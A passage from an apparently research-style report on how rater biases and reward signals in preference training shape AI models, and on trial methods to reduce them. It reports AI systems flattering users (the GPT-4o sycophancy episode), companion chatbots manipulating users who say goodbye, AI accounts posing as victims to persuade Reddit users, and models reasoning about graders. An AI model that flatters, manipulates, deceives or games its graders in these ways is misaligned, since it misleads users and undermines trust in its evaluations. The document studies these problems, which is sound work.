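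As a hypothetical example of how this could happen, suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 below an honest one, and users' clicks score it 0.8 above. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, the flattering answer ends up 0.24 below the honest one. If they make up half, it ends up 0.15 above, even though the scores from each signal are the same.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The model did well on its standard tests of behavior, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval had helped to train the model, so it was a poor check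 on whether the model was winning approval for bad reasons.

Two days after the release, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

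The update's sycophancy looks like an exploit that the model learned in training and that a product decision allowed to reach users. The evidence that it learned this from the thumbs-up reward is incomplete. OpenAI has not published a comparison that removes only that reward, and it says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Cheng and colleagues also found sycophancy across 11 deployed models, so it was not unique to this update.

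The decision may also have been more deliberate than OpenAI's account suggests. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025) summarizes a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The investigation found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that the model was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, but OpenAI kept the behavior because it brought users back.

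### Voters on public leaderboards

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by its visitors' votes. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated how much style affects these votes. They added a bonus for differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model, and measured the difference in length as:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

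By this measure, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. Length had a much larger effect than headings, lists or bold type. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Voters also seem to like enthusiasm. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used an AI model to classify the tone of each answer and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. If tone alone caused this, the effect would be a d of about 0.5, five times the upper estimate for naming a victim. But cheerful answers may also be better in other ways, and both analyses observed votes without changing the style of an answer. The tone voters prefer may also depend on what the user asked for. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because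 some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

The case of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick comes closer to a comparison of two versions. An experimental version ranked second on the LMArena leaderboard in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, but users noticed that the public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* reports that the public version ranked well behind the top models. The experimental version also dropped when Arena corrected for style and tone.

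The leaderboard's operators described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). Willison also quotes a remark from Meta that tuning a version that could reach the top of the leaderboard was "relatively easy". Nobody outside Meta knows exactly how the two versions differed, so style may not explain the whole gap.

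A company can also test many private versions and publish only the best. *Our response*, Arena's reply to critics of this practice, estimates that 50 such tests would add about 11 rating points with 3,000 votes, enough to win just under 52% of votes against an equally good model. The advantage fades as new votes arrive. But the estimate covers only the luck of picking the highest score, and a version that actually suits voters' tastes would keep its lead.

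### Invented victims on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some accounts posted made-up personal histories, including those of victims.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' short summary of the study, reports that they randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalized replies also used guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model made from the person's posting history. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had changed people's minds. For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts, and an AI judge picked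 one through a knockout tournament.

Posters on the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The table shows how often each kind of comment earned one.

| Comment | Share awarded a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human | 3% | 2–3% |

These figures are weak evidence that AI is three to six times as persuasive as people. The random assignment compared kinds of AI reply with each other, not AI with people. The human figure covers direct replies from anyone on the forum, including hasty ones, while each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. The generic AI replies also did better than about 96% of experienced users who had already earned many deltas. That comparison is fairer, but those users chose which posts to answer.

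The researchers also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had since been deleted. If none of the dropped posts had produced a delta, the AI's overall delta rate would fall from about 15% to 7%. Outsiders cannot easily check such problems, because the researchers abandoned the study after a backlash, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

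Knowing about the poster added almost nothing here. By contrast, EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion* describes an experiment in which GPT-4, when it had people's personal information, was far more likely than a human opponent to change their opinion in a debate.

The summary doesn't compare comments with and without an invented history, so we can't tell whether posing as a victim helped. Even if it did, a biased intuition might not be the cause. Firsthand experience is often relevant evidence, so a poster who trusted a false account would have been deceived, but not necessarily biased.

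The system's set-up explains its behavior better than training on approval does. The researchers built it to change minds and had a judge select its drafts. The model trained on successful comments did worst, but it learned by copying people's comments, which differs from preference training.

The forum's moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation" and said the researchers had broken rules against undisclosed AI and bots, according to Dataconomy. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the moderators also rejected the novelty of the research as an excuse. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The researchers replied that the potential benefits justified the work, and that one of them had reviewed every comment for harmful content. The university's ethics committee had approved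 the study, and the university stood by that approval, but the lead researcher received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many earn more when people use them for longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations on each of six apps, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving.

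The replies from five of the six apps were judged emotionally manipulative 37% of the time. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no manipulative replies, and including it would lower the average to 31%.

The researchers then tested the tactics in controlled experiments. In one, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. In another, 1,137 people read one of these replies, with the neutral one made plainer, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

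| Reply to the goodbye | Average number of further messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 0.93 | 70 |
| Refusal to let the user go | 1.59 | 74 |

Every tactic kept people talking, but three also made people significantly more inclined to quit. A model trained to maximize messages could therefore learn behavior that users dislike. Training on users' ratings might remove the pleas and refusals but leave the hint, which increased messages the most without significantly affecting the intention to quit.

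Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed, even though the plea casts the chatbot as a victim. Curiosity explained a small part of the hint's effect, and anger led people to send extra messages after every tactic. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

The experiments used fixed replies, so they show what the tactics do but not why the apps use them. De Freitas and colleagues say that the cause could be training, developers' instructions or an unplanned effect of fine-tuning, and that designers may not know how common the tactics are. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so a clingy reply there could also come from the creator's description of the character. Flourish gave no such replies, which suggests that companies can avoid them, but this doesn't show which of their choices matters.

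### Developers' tests in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, covers manipulation and sycophancy. In the manipulation test, a version with reduced safety training ran campaigns on simulated social media to discourage voters or inflame social divisions. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 23.5 and 26.0 for Claude Opus 5.

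Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were near the maximum and AI models played the targets. The fully trained model refused to run the campaigns. This test measures whether a model can manipulate people when an operator tells it to, not whether preference training has taught it to manipulate them unasked.

To test for sycophancy, one AI model probed the new model in about 4,100 simulated sessions, and another scored its behavior. The new model was less sycophantic than its predecessors but more discouraging or moralizing than Claude Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic similarly reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more moralizing. Training against flattery may therefore make models more discouraging or moralizing, though these comparisons can't establish the cause.

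Anthropic also checked how often the model reasoned about a grader that its instructions had not mentioned. Early in reinforcement learning, it did so in most long coding tasks. In training on alignment, helpfulness and honesty, the rate was about 5% by the end. Anthropic believes that most of these cases involved no exploitation of the grader. But a model would need beliefs about a rater to tailor its moral appeals to them deliberately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks similar reasoning under the name "verbalized metagaming".

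The headings of Anthropic's card and the metrics of its behavioral audit don't include any of the four moral biases by name. The card's section on bias covers political slant and social stereotypes. The closest measure is "important omissions", which counts failures to mention facts that the user would clearly find important. It should catch an answer to the $10,000 question that leaves out the malaria nets' expected benefit. But an AI judge, Claude Mythos 5, scores the answers, so the omission is counted only if the judge notices it.

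## Trials of rating formats that could reduce the biases

Developers can change what raters see and what questions they answer. The best-tested change is showing the figures for two causes side by side, which makes people give much more weight to how many would benefit. Asking about one person before a group helps in some layouts and backfires in others. Presenting every affected party's side also changes judgments, though not always toward a neutral middle. Psychologists tested these three formats on people acting as donors, policymakers and jurors, not on raters of AI answers. The other formats covered here, such as neutral restatement, are only proposals for rating moral advice.

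### Judging both causes together

Joint evaluation means judging options side by side, and separate evaluation means judging each one alone. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reviewed many studies in which people's preferences reversed between the two. Hsee (1996) proposed in *The evaluability hypothesis* that this happens when one feature is easy to judge alone and another is not. In one of his experiments, people who saw only one of two dictionaries offered more for the one in perfect condition than for the one with twice as many entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. A torn cover is obviously a flaw, but few people know how many entries a dictionary should have until they can compare two.

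The number of victims is also hard to judge without a comparison. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) cites a study in which people who saw only one number offered no more to save 200 polar bears than 100. When they saw both numbers, they offered almost twice as much for the 200.

Joint evaluation may also weaken the influence of emotion, and Bazerman and colleagues (2011) recommend it for that reason in *Joint evaluation as a real-world tool for managing emotional assessments of morality*. *The Morality of Joint versus Separate Decisions* (Bazerman, 2015) adds that it could make decisions more consistent with people's long-term preferences. That standard is close to this report's test of bias, which depends on what raters would say after seeing all the facts.

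Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, tested the idea on 185 students who had just earned 20 shekels. The students could donate to one sick child, to a group of seven, or to either, depending on which appeals they saw. All the appeals gave names, ages and photographs. Average gifts, in shekels, were:

| What students saw | To one child | To seven children | Total |
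|---|---|---|---|
| One appeal only | 9.50 | 5.60 | – |
| Both, free to give to each | 2.45 | 3.04 | 5.49 |
| Both, could give to only one | 2.29 | 5.29 | 7.58 |

The preference for the single child disappeared when students saw both appeals and reversed when they had to choose between them. But the seven children received no more than when students saw their appeal alone. Students who saw only the single child gave more than students who saw both appeals gave in total. Joint evaluation, like the lesson in the first Rokia experiment, worked mainly by reducing gifts to one child. This matters less in preference training, which uses only the gap between two scores.

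Later studies have mostly failed to find the original preference for one child, so Erlandsson's larger experiments are a better guide. In two of them, a total of 1,980 participants rated medical projects from 0 to 100. One project would treat a single identified patient, and another would treat three unidentified patients at the same cost.

| Patients | One identified, rated alone | Three unidentified, rated alone | One identified, side by side | Three unidentified, side by side |
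|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children with cancer | 80 | 80 | 63 | 87 |
| Adults with COVID-19 | 56 | 60 | 49 | 77 |

Participants barely distinguished a project for one patient from a project for three until they saw both. When other participants had to choose between the projects, only 13% in each experiment chose the one for the single identified patient.

Joint evaluation did less to reduce the effect of identifying patients. When both projects would treat three patients, participants who saw only one project rated the identified patients 8 to 10 points higher. Participants who saw both projects still rated them about 5 points higher. In separate evaluation, a random rating of the identified patients would be higher than a random rating of the unidentified ones about 61% of the time. The upper estimate from donation studies, a d of 0.10, implies only 53%, so identifying victims may affect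 ratings more than donations. The same participants did not set aside significantly more money for the identified patients.

Forcing people to choose can also exaggerate weak preferences. Of 75 people who divided money between a project for six women and one for six men, 63 split it equally. When Erlandsson made other people choose one project, 78% picked the one for women, although those with no preference could use a random number generator to decide. Preference training often records only which answer the rater preferred, so a rater who sees two causes as equally good needs a way to record a tie.

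### Two answers are not two causes

Annotators usually compare two answers, but this is not joint evaluation of the causes the answers discuss. Suppose both drafts about the $10,000 tell the child's story and omit the nets' expected benefit. A rater can compare the drafts' warmth, length and clarity, but neither draft gives her anything to compare with the one child's life, so she will probably choose the better-told story.

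If only one draft gives the figures, the rater is more likely to notice the difference. But one cause is then described with a story and the other with figures, while Erlandsson's participants saw both projects described the same way. The rating screen should therefore show the same facts about both causes, whatever the drafts include.

Choosing those facts is easy here because the user named both causes. If she had asked only whether to pay for the operation, whoever added malaria nets to the screen would be choosing what the operation was compared with. A different alternative could make the same answer look better or worse.

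Joint evaluation doesn't always bring people closer to one moral view. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2017) asked 300 people about two runaway boxcars. In the first case, flipping a switch would divert the boxcar from three workers onto a track where it would kill one. In the second, a switch would drop a man in front of the boxcar, killing him but saving five. When people saw only one case, 76% of those shown the first would divert the boxcar, and 41% of those shown the second would drop the man. When people saw both cases and had time for only one switch, 45% would drop the man, 18% would divert the boxcar and 37% would do nothing.

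Dropping the man saves the most lives, and doing nothing avoids actively harming anyone. Diverting the boxcar fits a third principle, which permits harm as a side effect but not as a means. Many people seem to follow this principle when they judge a single case, but few can state it. Joint evaluation may therefore favor views that are easy to put into words over equally defensible views that are harder to express. Sunstein (2018) also notes in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that we can't tell from reversals alone whether either way of judging is reliable.

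Joint evaluation may also fail with AI judges, since the models in Raiyan's experiments strongly favored Rokia even with both appeals in view.

### Asking about one person first

Unit asking provides some of the benefit of comparison without showing people two causes. The researcher tells people about a group, asks what they would give to one member, and then asks what they would give to the whole group. Someone who has just offered $10 for one child may feel inconsistent offering only $15 for twenty.

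*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) found that unit asking nearly doubled hypothetical gifts. Average offers toward Christmas presents for 20 poor children rose from $47 to $90 in one experiment and from $55 to $106 in another. For 20 children with cancer, they rose from $42 to $79. Individual offers varied so widely that the method explained only about 1.5% to 3% of the variation.

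Pictures and personal stories did not increase gifts in any of these three experiments. In the cancer experiment, people who read a letter about a girl who had died gave less ($56) than people who read about the hospital's work ($71). Unit asking worked with or without identified victims, but the usual identifiable victim effect never appeared, so the researchers couldn't test whether unit asking reduces it.

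Other results are less encouraging. The research blog Data Colada repeated the original unit-asking experiment in two versions and found effects of d = 0.24 and 0.48, compared with 0.88 in the original. It also pointed out that people who offer a small amount for one child might anchor on it. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* extended the method to a series of questions and is subtitled "an unsuccessful quest for scope sensitivity".

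Asking people about helping one person before asking about helping a group can backfire if that person does not belong to the group. In *The potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity*, Moche, Erlandsson and colleagues (2023) asked people to act as policymakers and rate aid projects. Motivation to help 20 children averaged 76 out of 100 among participants who had first rated a separate project for one child, and 82 among those who rated only the project for 20. In a later experiment, the researchers told participants about all 20 children before asking about one of them. Motivation to help the group then averaged 87, compared with 82 without the extra question.

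Moche and colleagues suggest that people who first help a separate person may feel that they have done their part or that they have less money to spend. They also list moral licensing as a possible cause. The method had no reliable benefit when participants stated the cost they would accept instead of their motivation.

These results suggest that unit asking on the $10,000 question would work better if both questions were about the nets. The format would tell a rater that the nets are expected to save two children, ask how much saving one of those two matters, and then ask about saving both. The more obvious approach, asking about the named child and then about the children the nets would save, would mix two causes and might make her care less about the children saved by the nets.

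### Hearing from everyone affected

A vivid account from one person can draw attention away from others who need the same help. *Balancing Emotional Scales*, by Kahhale, Hackel and Zaki, cites an experiment in which people who watched an interview with a terminally ill child became more likely to move that child up a waiting list ahead of another child. Hearing from both children might correct this.

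Kahhale and colleagues tested a similar idea with mock jurors, who recommended a prison sentence for a man guilty of car burglary and assault. The jurors read the facts of the crime and then the victim's statement, the defendant's, both or neither. Average sentences, in years, were:

| Statements read | First experiment (183 people) | Second experiment (233 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.2 | 4.5 |
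| Victim's | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Defendant's | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Both | 3.2 | 3.0 |

The defendant's statement shortened sentences in both experiments, even when jurors also received the victim's statement, while the victim's statement lengthened sentences only in the first experiment. Kahhale and colleagues think jurors sympathize with the victim by default, so the victim's statement adds little, while the defendant's gives them a perspective they would not otherwise consider.

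They also examined 918,152 prison records from 21 US states. Sentences for robbery, rape and assault did not change significantly after states passed laws on victims' rights or victims' statements. This fits their explanation, but they compared sentences before and after the laws, not cases with and without a statement.

Jurors who read both statements recommended shorter sentences, on average, than jurors who read neither. Since there is no agreed correct sentence, we can't tell whether the extra information removed a bias or added one.

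The $10,000 question is also difficult because nobody knows which children the nets would save, so none of them can give a statement. A developer could pair the named child's story with an equally long description of a typical child at risk of malaria. But one description for each cause might suggest that each has one life at stake, so the figures would have to stay on the screen.

### Restating and reversing the wording

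In neutral restatement, someone would rewrite both answers in the same plain form before the rater scores them. The form would list the recommendation, the expected benefit of each option, the certainty of each estimate and the reasons given. Someone restating the story answer would have to write "not stated" beside the nets' benefit, which would make the omission much easier to see.

Restatement can remove a framing effect completely, as when everyone chose the better pair of gambles once Tversky and Kahneman combined the figures. But moral questions rarely have such a clear answer. The person or AI model that restates an answer could also introduce an error or a new slant, or remove an informative detail from the story.

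Another proposal is to have raters score the same answer under reversed wording. One version would describe how many people live and the other how many die. Suppose the first wording adds a bias b to the answer's quality q, and the second subtracts the same amount:

average score = ((q + b) + (q − b)) / 2 = q

If the two wordings shift the score by equal amounts in opposite directions, half the difference between the two scores is the size of the bias. If one wording adds 0.3 and the other subtracts 0.1, the average is still 0.1 too high. When two answers are compared, that error would cancel out only if both answers had it.

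A rater who sees both versions may recognize the answer and repeat her first score to look consistent. Using different raters avoids this but doubles the work. The method also requires two equivalent wordings, and "killing" and "letting die" may not be equivalent.

### Rubrics and claims of virtue

A rubric can have one score for facts and numbers and another for tone. This should make it harder for a moving story to earn credit for completeness, but the developer must still decide how to combine the scores. Suppose the comparison answer gets 5 for facts and 3 for tone, and the story answer gets 2 and 5. With equal weights, the comparison answer wins by 4 to 3.5. If tone counts for 70%, the story answer wins by 4.1 to 3.6.

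The order of the questions may matter too. In another experiment by the unit-asking researchers, people who rated their feelings before deciding on a gift offered an average of $60, compared with $46 for people who decided first. A rubric that starts by asking how moving an answer is might strengthen the influence of emotion. Scoring facts first seems safer, although the experiment was about giving, not rating.

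Raters can score only facts they can check, so a rubric that rewards unchecked numbers could encourage a model to invent them.

To reduce moral licensing, a developer could hide sentences in which the model advertises its own compassion or honesty. Raters might then be less forgiving of omissions, but no one has shown that a model's claims of virtue make raters lenient in the way students were toward the charitable hacker. Hiding a statement that every child's life counts equally might also remove a premise of the model's argument, and hiding an admission that a figure is uncertain would remove useful information.

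### Waiting for the outcome

Developers could also collect ratings after users learn how the advice turned out. A reassuring answer about a quarrel with a friend may seem excellent at first, but much worse a month later if the friend still isn't speaking to the user. Delayed ratings would depend less on how pleasant the advice was to read.

However, it could make the identifiable victim effect worse. A user who pays for the operation may later see a photograph of a healthy, grateful child, but if she buys the nets, she will see only a statistic, because nobody can tell which two children would otherwise have died.

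Outcomes also depend on luck. An operation with a 95% chance of success may fail, and a user who rates the advice afterwards may blame the model for a sensible recommendation. Showing raters the average result across many similar decisions would be fairer, but measuring that result for malaria nets could take years.

### One protocol, step by step

The table combines several formats into a protocol for the $10,000 question. The times are made up for illustration, and the full combination is untested.

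| Step | What the rater sees and does | Main target | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a card giving the cost, expected lives saved and certainty for both the operation and the nets | Identifiable victim effect and scope insensitivity | 1 |
| 2 | Judges how much it matters to save one of the two children the nets would be expected to save, then both | Scope insensitivity | 1 |
| 3 | Reads equally long descriptions of the named child and a typical child at risk of malaria | Identifiable victim effect | 2 |
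| 4 | Scores the facts and numbers in neutral restatements of both answers, without the model's claims of virtue | Omissions, framing and moral licensing | 3 |
| 5 | Reads the original answers and scores how well their tone and stories help the user, with ties allowed | Loss of useful emotion | 3 |
| 6 | A second rater repeats steps 1–5 with the wording about lives and deaths reversed | Framing | 10 |

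At step 4, the rater sees that the story answer recommends the operation but does not state what the nets would achieve. The card has already given her the figures, so without the restatement she might fill the gap from memory and forget that the user would have only the answer.

She may still prefer the operation. The protocol has no question about which cause she would fund, and a well-argued answer in favor of the operation can get full marks for facts. At step 5, she can also reward a story that explains what the illness is like.

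In the earlier calculation, the story answer's bias bonus of 0.8 outweighed its deficit of 0.5 in quality. The protocol would only need to reduce the bonus below 0.5 for the comparison answer to score higher. If the bonus fell to 0.2, the story answer would win 43% of comparisons instead of 57%. After the same training as before (β = 0.1), the story answer's share of outputs would be about 0.6% instead of 69%.

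### The cost in time and emotion

If an ordinary comparison takes three minutes and one under the protocol takes 20, raters can complete 20,000 ordinary comparisons in 1,000 hours, but only 3,000 under the protocol. The typical random error in an average would be about 2.6 times as large with the protocol. That may be worth accepting for moral questions, where more ordinary ratings would not remove a bias that raters share, but it would make little sense for questions about formatting a spreadsheet.

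A developer could save time by starting with the card and the neutral restatement, which address the missing figures most directly. The second rater takes half of the total time and would be worth adding mainly when an answer's wording could favor one option. Testing each step separately would show whether its benefit justifies the time and money it takes. Some steps may interfere with each other. In the 2024 cancer experiment, asking about feelings first increased gifts only when people had not gone through unit asking.

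Removing emotion can also hide real differences in quality. The third answer, which puts the figures beside the child's story, might have a quality of 1.2, compared with 1.0 for the figures alone. If raters saw only neutral restatements, both answers could score 1.0, and training would not favor the better one. If the scores reflected the correct gap of 0.2, the same training would multiply the odds of the third answer over the figures alone by about 7.

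## Trials of corrected rewards and AI help for raters

Developers can also correct the reward afterwards without changing the raters' task, or give raters an AI assistant that points out what they may have missed. Corrections have worked well in experiments where researchers already knew which answers were biased, but those experiments dealt with reasoning errors and writing style, not advice about whom to help. Current AI models can often tell that a text plays on its readers' biases, but they are poor at finding the passage that does it, which limits how much they can help raters.

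### Giving suspect picks less weight

Standard preference training treats every pick as equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let the reliability vary. An AI judge reads the question, the two answers and the rater's pick, then estimates the probability D that the pick reflects a cognitive bias. A formula turns this estimate into a weight between 0 and 1:

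w = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the threshold at which the weight falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, which makes the formula work almost like a switch. A pick with a 30% chance of bias gets a weight of 0.95, and a pick with a 50% chance gets 0.05. The weight then enters the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w(rA − rB)))

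When w is close to 0, the predicted chance stays near 50% whatever the scores are, so the rater's pick hardly affects the scores. Horter and colleagues call w the rater's rationality.

The researchers tested the method on simulated raters. They used multiple-choice questions that can lead people into known errors, such as judging a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They turned each question into a choice between a correct answer and a biased one, and set how often the simulated raters would prefer the biased answer. They then trained Mistral 7B, which had chosen the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training.

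| Share of picks favoring the biased answer | Correct after standard training | Correct after weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Three-quarters | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| Five-sixths | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The gains depended on whether the judge could recognize the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the method beat standard training by more than 80 percentage points. For the four it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find cases where the judge consistently favored the wrong answer, and reversed its scores in those cases. A developer can't do this for the $10,000 question without first deciding which answer is right.

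The judge has to consider the rater's choice as well as the question. In a smaller test, weights based only on whether a question was likely to provoke bias left accuracy at 9.4%, compared with 54.6% for weights based on the chosen answer. Similarly, discounting every rating on a question about charity would also discount the choices of raters who had noticed the missing figures.

The method can also overcorrect. Suppose raters pick the story answer 57% of the time, as in the earlier example. The judge gives each of those picks a 50% chance of being biased and gives the other picks almost no chance. A reward model that fits the weighted picks would score the comparison answer about 3.3 points higher, although its true lead in quality is only 0.5. Unbiased raters would still choose the story answer 38% of the time, but the method discards nearly all of those picks too.

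Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people risks paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational. This defense is reasonable for the bank teller problem but much weaker for the preference for helping identified victims, because the average effect is close to zero and some philosophers defend the preference.

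### Retraining on rewritten answers

Developers who know which feature a reward model overvalues can train it further to disregard that feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tried this with length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. To measure the overvaluation, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to add one of these features, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions had been through the rewriter, so any other changes it tends to make should have affected them equally.

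The researchers had three people judge each of 100 such pairs per feature. The reward models' preferences differed from the majority's 39.4% of the time on average, and more than half the time for vagueness and jargon. Some of these preferences may have come from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers in that data used a list, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time.

To retrain the reward model, the researchers found pairs in which neither answer had the feature. They had GPT-4o add it to the answer that people had not preferred, then trained the reward model to keep scoring that answer lower than the other. The model's average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%. Disagreement dropped by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

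The rise for sycophancy may not be a failure, because the reward models already scored sycophantic answers lower than people did, and training them further against sycophancy moved their scores away from people's preferences. The same would happen with a moral bias that raters share. If raters favored a named child for reasons they would disown, a reward model whose scores didn't depend on the name would match their ratings less well. A developer would therefore have to compare the model's scores with what raters think after seeing all the facts.

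The same method could be used to add a child's name and age to losing answers about charity. But if every new example with a named child loses, the reward model may learn to penalize any answer that names a child, including useful ones that give figures alongside the story. The training data would also need pairs in which the answer with the story wins because the story explains something.

### Searching for unknown biases

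Both methods require knowing which bias to look for. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated the search for new biases. A language model reads a set of answers with their reward scores and suggests features that might explain the high scores. Other models then rewrite answers with and without each feature, changing as little else as possible. The program keeps the features that raise an answer's reward score but make it worse according to an AI judge, uses a language model to generate variations on them, and repeats the process.

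Repeating the process can reveal biases that nobody would have guessed. In a search on political questions, the program first tried spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward model's scores. It then tried repeated words, which lowered them even more, and extra spaces between words, which raised them. The search eventually found that a leading public reward model often gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words.

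The program produced 17 candidates across 20 topics, and 10 of them held up on new questions. For questions about events that never happened, one candidate was an unsourced quotation from a named official, so the researchers went on to test invented details in general. Adding such details raised the reward by an average of 2.52 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer with that advantage should win about 93% of comparisons, but the AI judge preferred the answers with invented details only 16% of the time.

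A search of this kind could easily miss a moral bias, because a feature counts only if the AI judge rates answers worse for having it. If the judge, like the reward model, favors answers with named children, the program drops the feature. The researchers also discouraged features that require large changes to an answer, which could rule out adding a whole life story. They say they probably haven't found every bias, since 13 topics produced no candidates. For moral advice, a developer could replace the AI judge, at least for the final candidates, with people who have seen both versions of an answer and the full facts.

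### The same answer to different wordings

Consistency training works on the chat model directly and doesn't use a reward. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, started with plain multiple-choice questions and added a remark in which the user favored a wrong answer. They recorded the model's answer to the plain question, then trained it to give that answer to the altered one. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the quantity that this training reduces. For a single altered question, it is:

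loss = −log π(y | altered question)

Here y is the answer to the plain question, and π is the probability that the model gives the same answer to the altered question. The loss is about 2.3 when that probability is 10% and about 0.1 when it is 90%.

A second version of the method trains the model so that its internal activity, instead of its words, matches across the two questions. Before trying it, Irpan and colleagues copied a small Gemma model's activity on the plain question into the model as it processed the altered one. The model then resisted the user's suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Both forms of training reduced sycophancy about equally in Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without making them less accurate on ordinary questions.

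Consistency training could be used to teach a model to give the same advice whether the disease problem is worded in terms of lives saved or deaths. A user's mistaken hint is clearly the part of a prompt to ignore, but neither wording of the disease problem is neutral, so the developer would have to choose which answer the model should copy. If that answer is biased, the training spreads the bias to the other wording. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* also cites a 2026 result by Africa and Mani that this kind of training can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

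The method also makes the chat model less sensitive to how questions are worded, but exploits depend on raters' sensitivity to how answers are worded. A developer could address this by applying the method to an AI judge, training it to give an answer the same score after a rewrite that changes only the emphasis. Irpan and colleagues did not test the method on judges.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) give a reason not to rely on consistency as the measure of success in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. A small Gemma 4 model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from an assigned viewpoint, such as utilitarianism. It then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and training rewarded the arguments it preferred. The table shows how the model did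 on other moral questions.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with whoever told the story, whichever side that was | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model's answers became more consistent across different orderings of the options, but its moral judgment did not improve. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will use the easiest premise available, which is the one the user supplied.

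This means that resistance to one irrelevant feature may not carry over to another. It doesn't refute Irpan and colleagues, who trained directly against the hint they wanted the model to ignore and checked accuracy separately. A model that recommends the named child's operation under every wording is consistent, even if it never mentions the nets.

### Warning raters about biased passages

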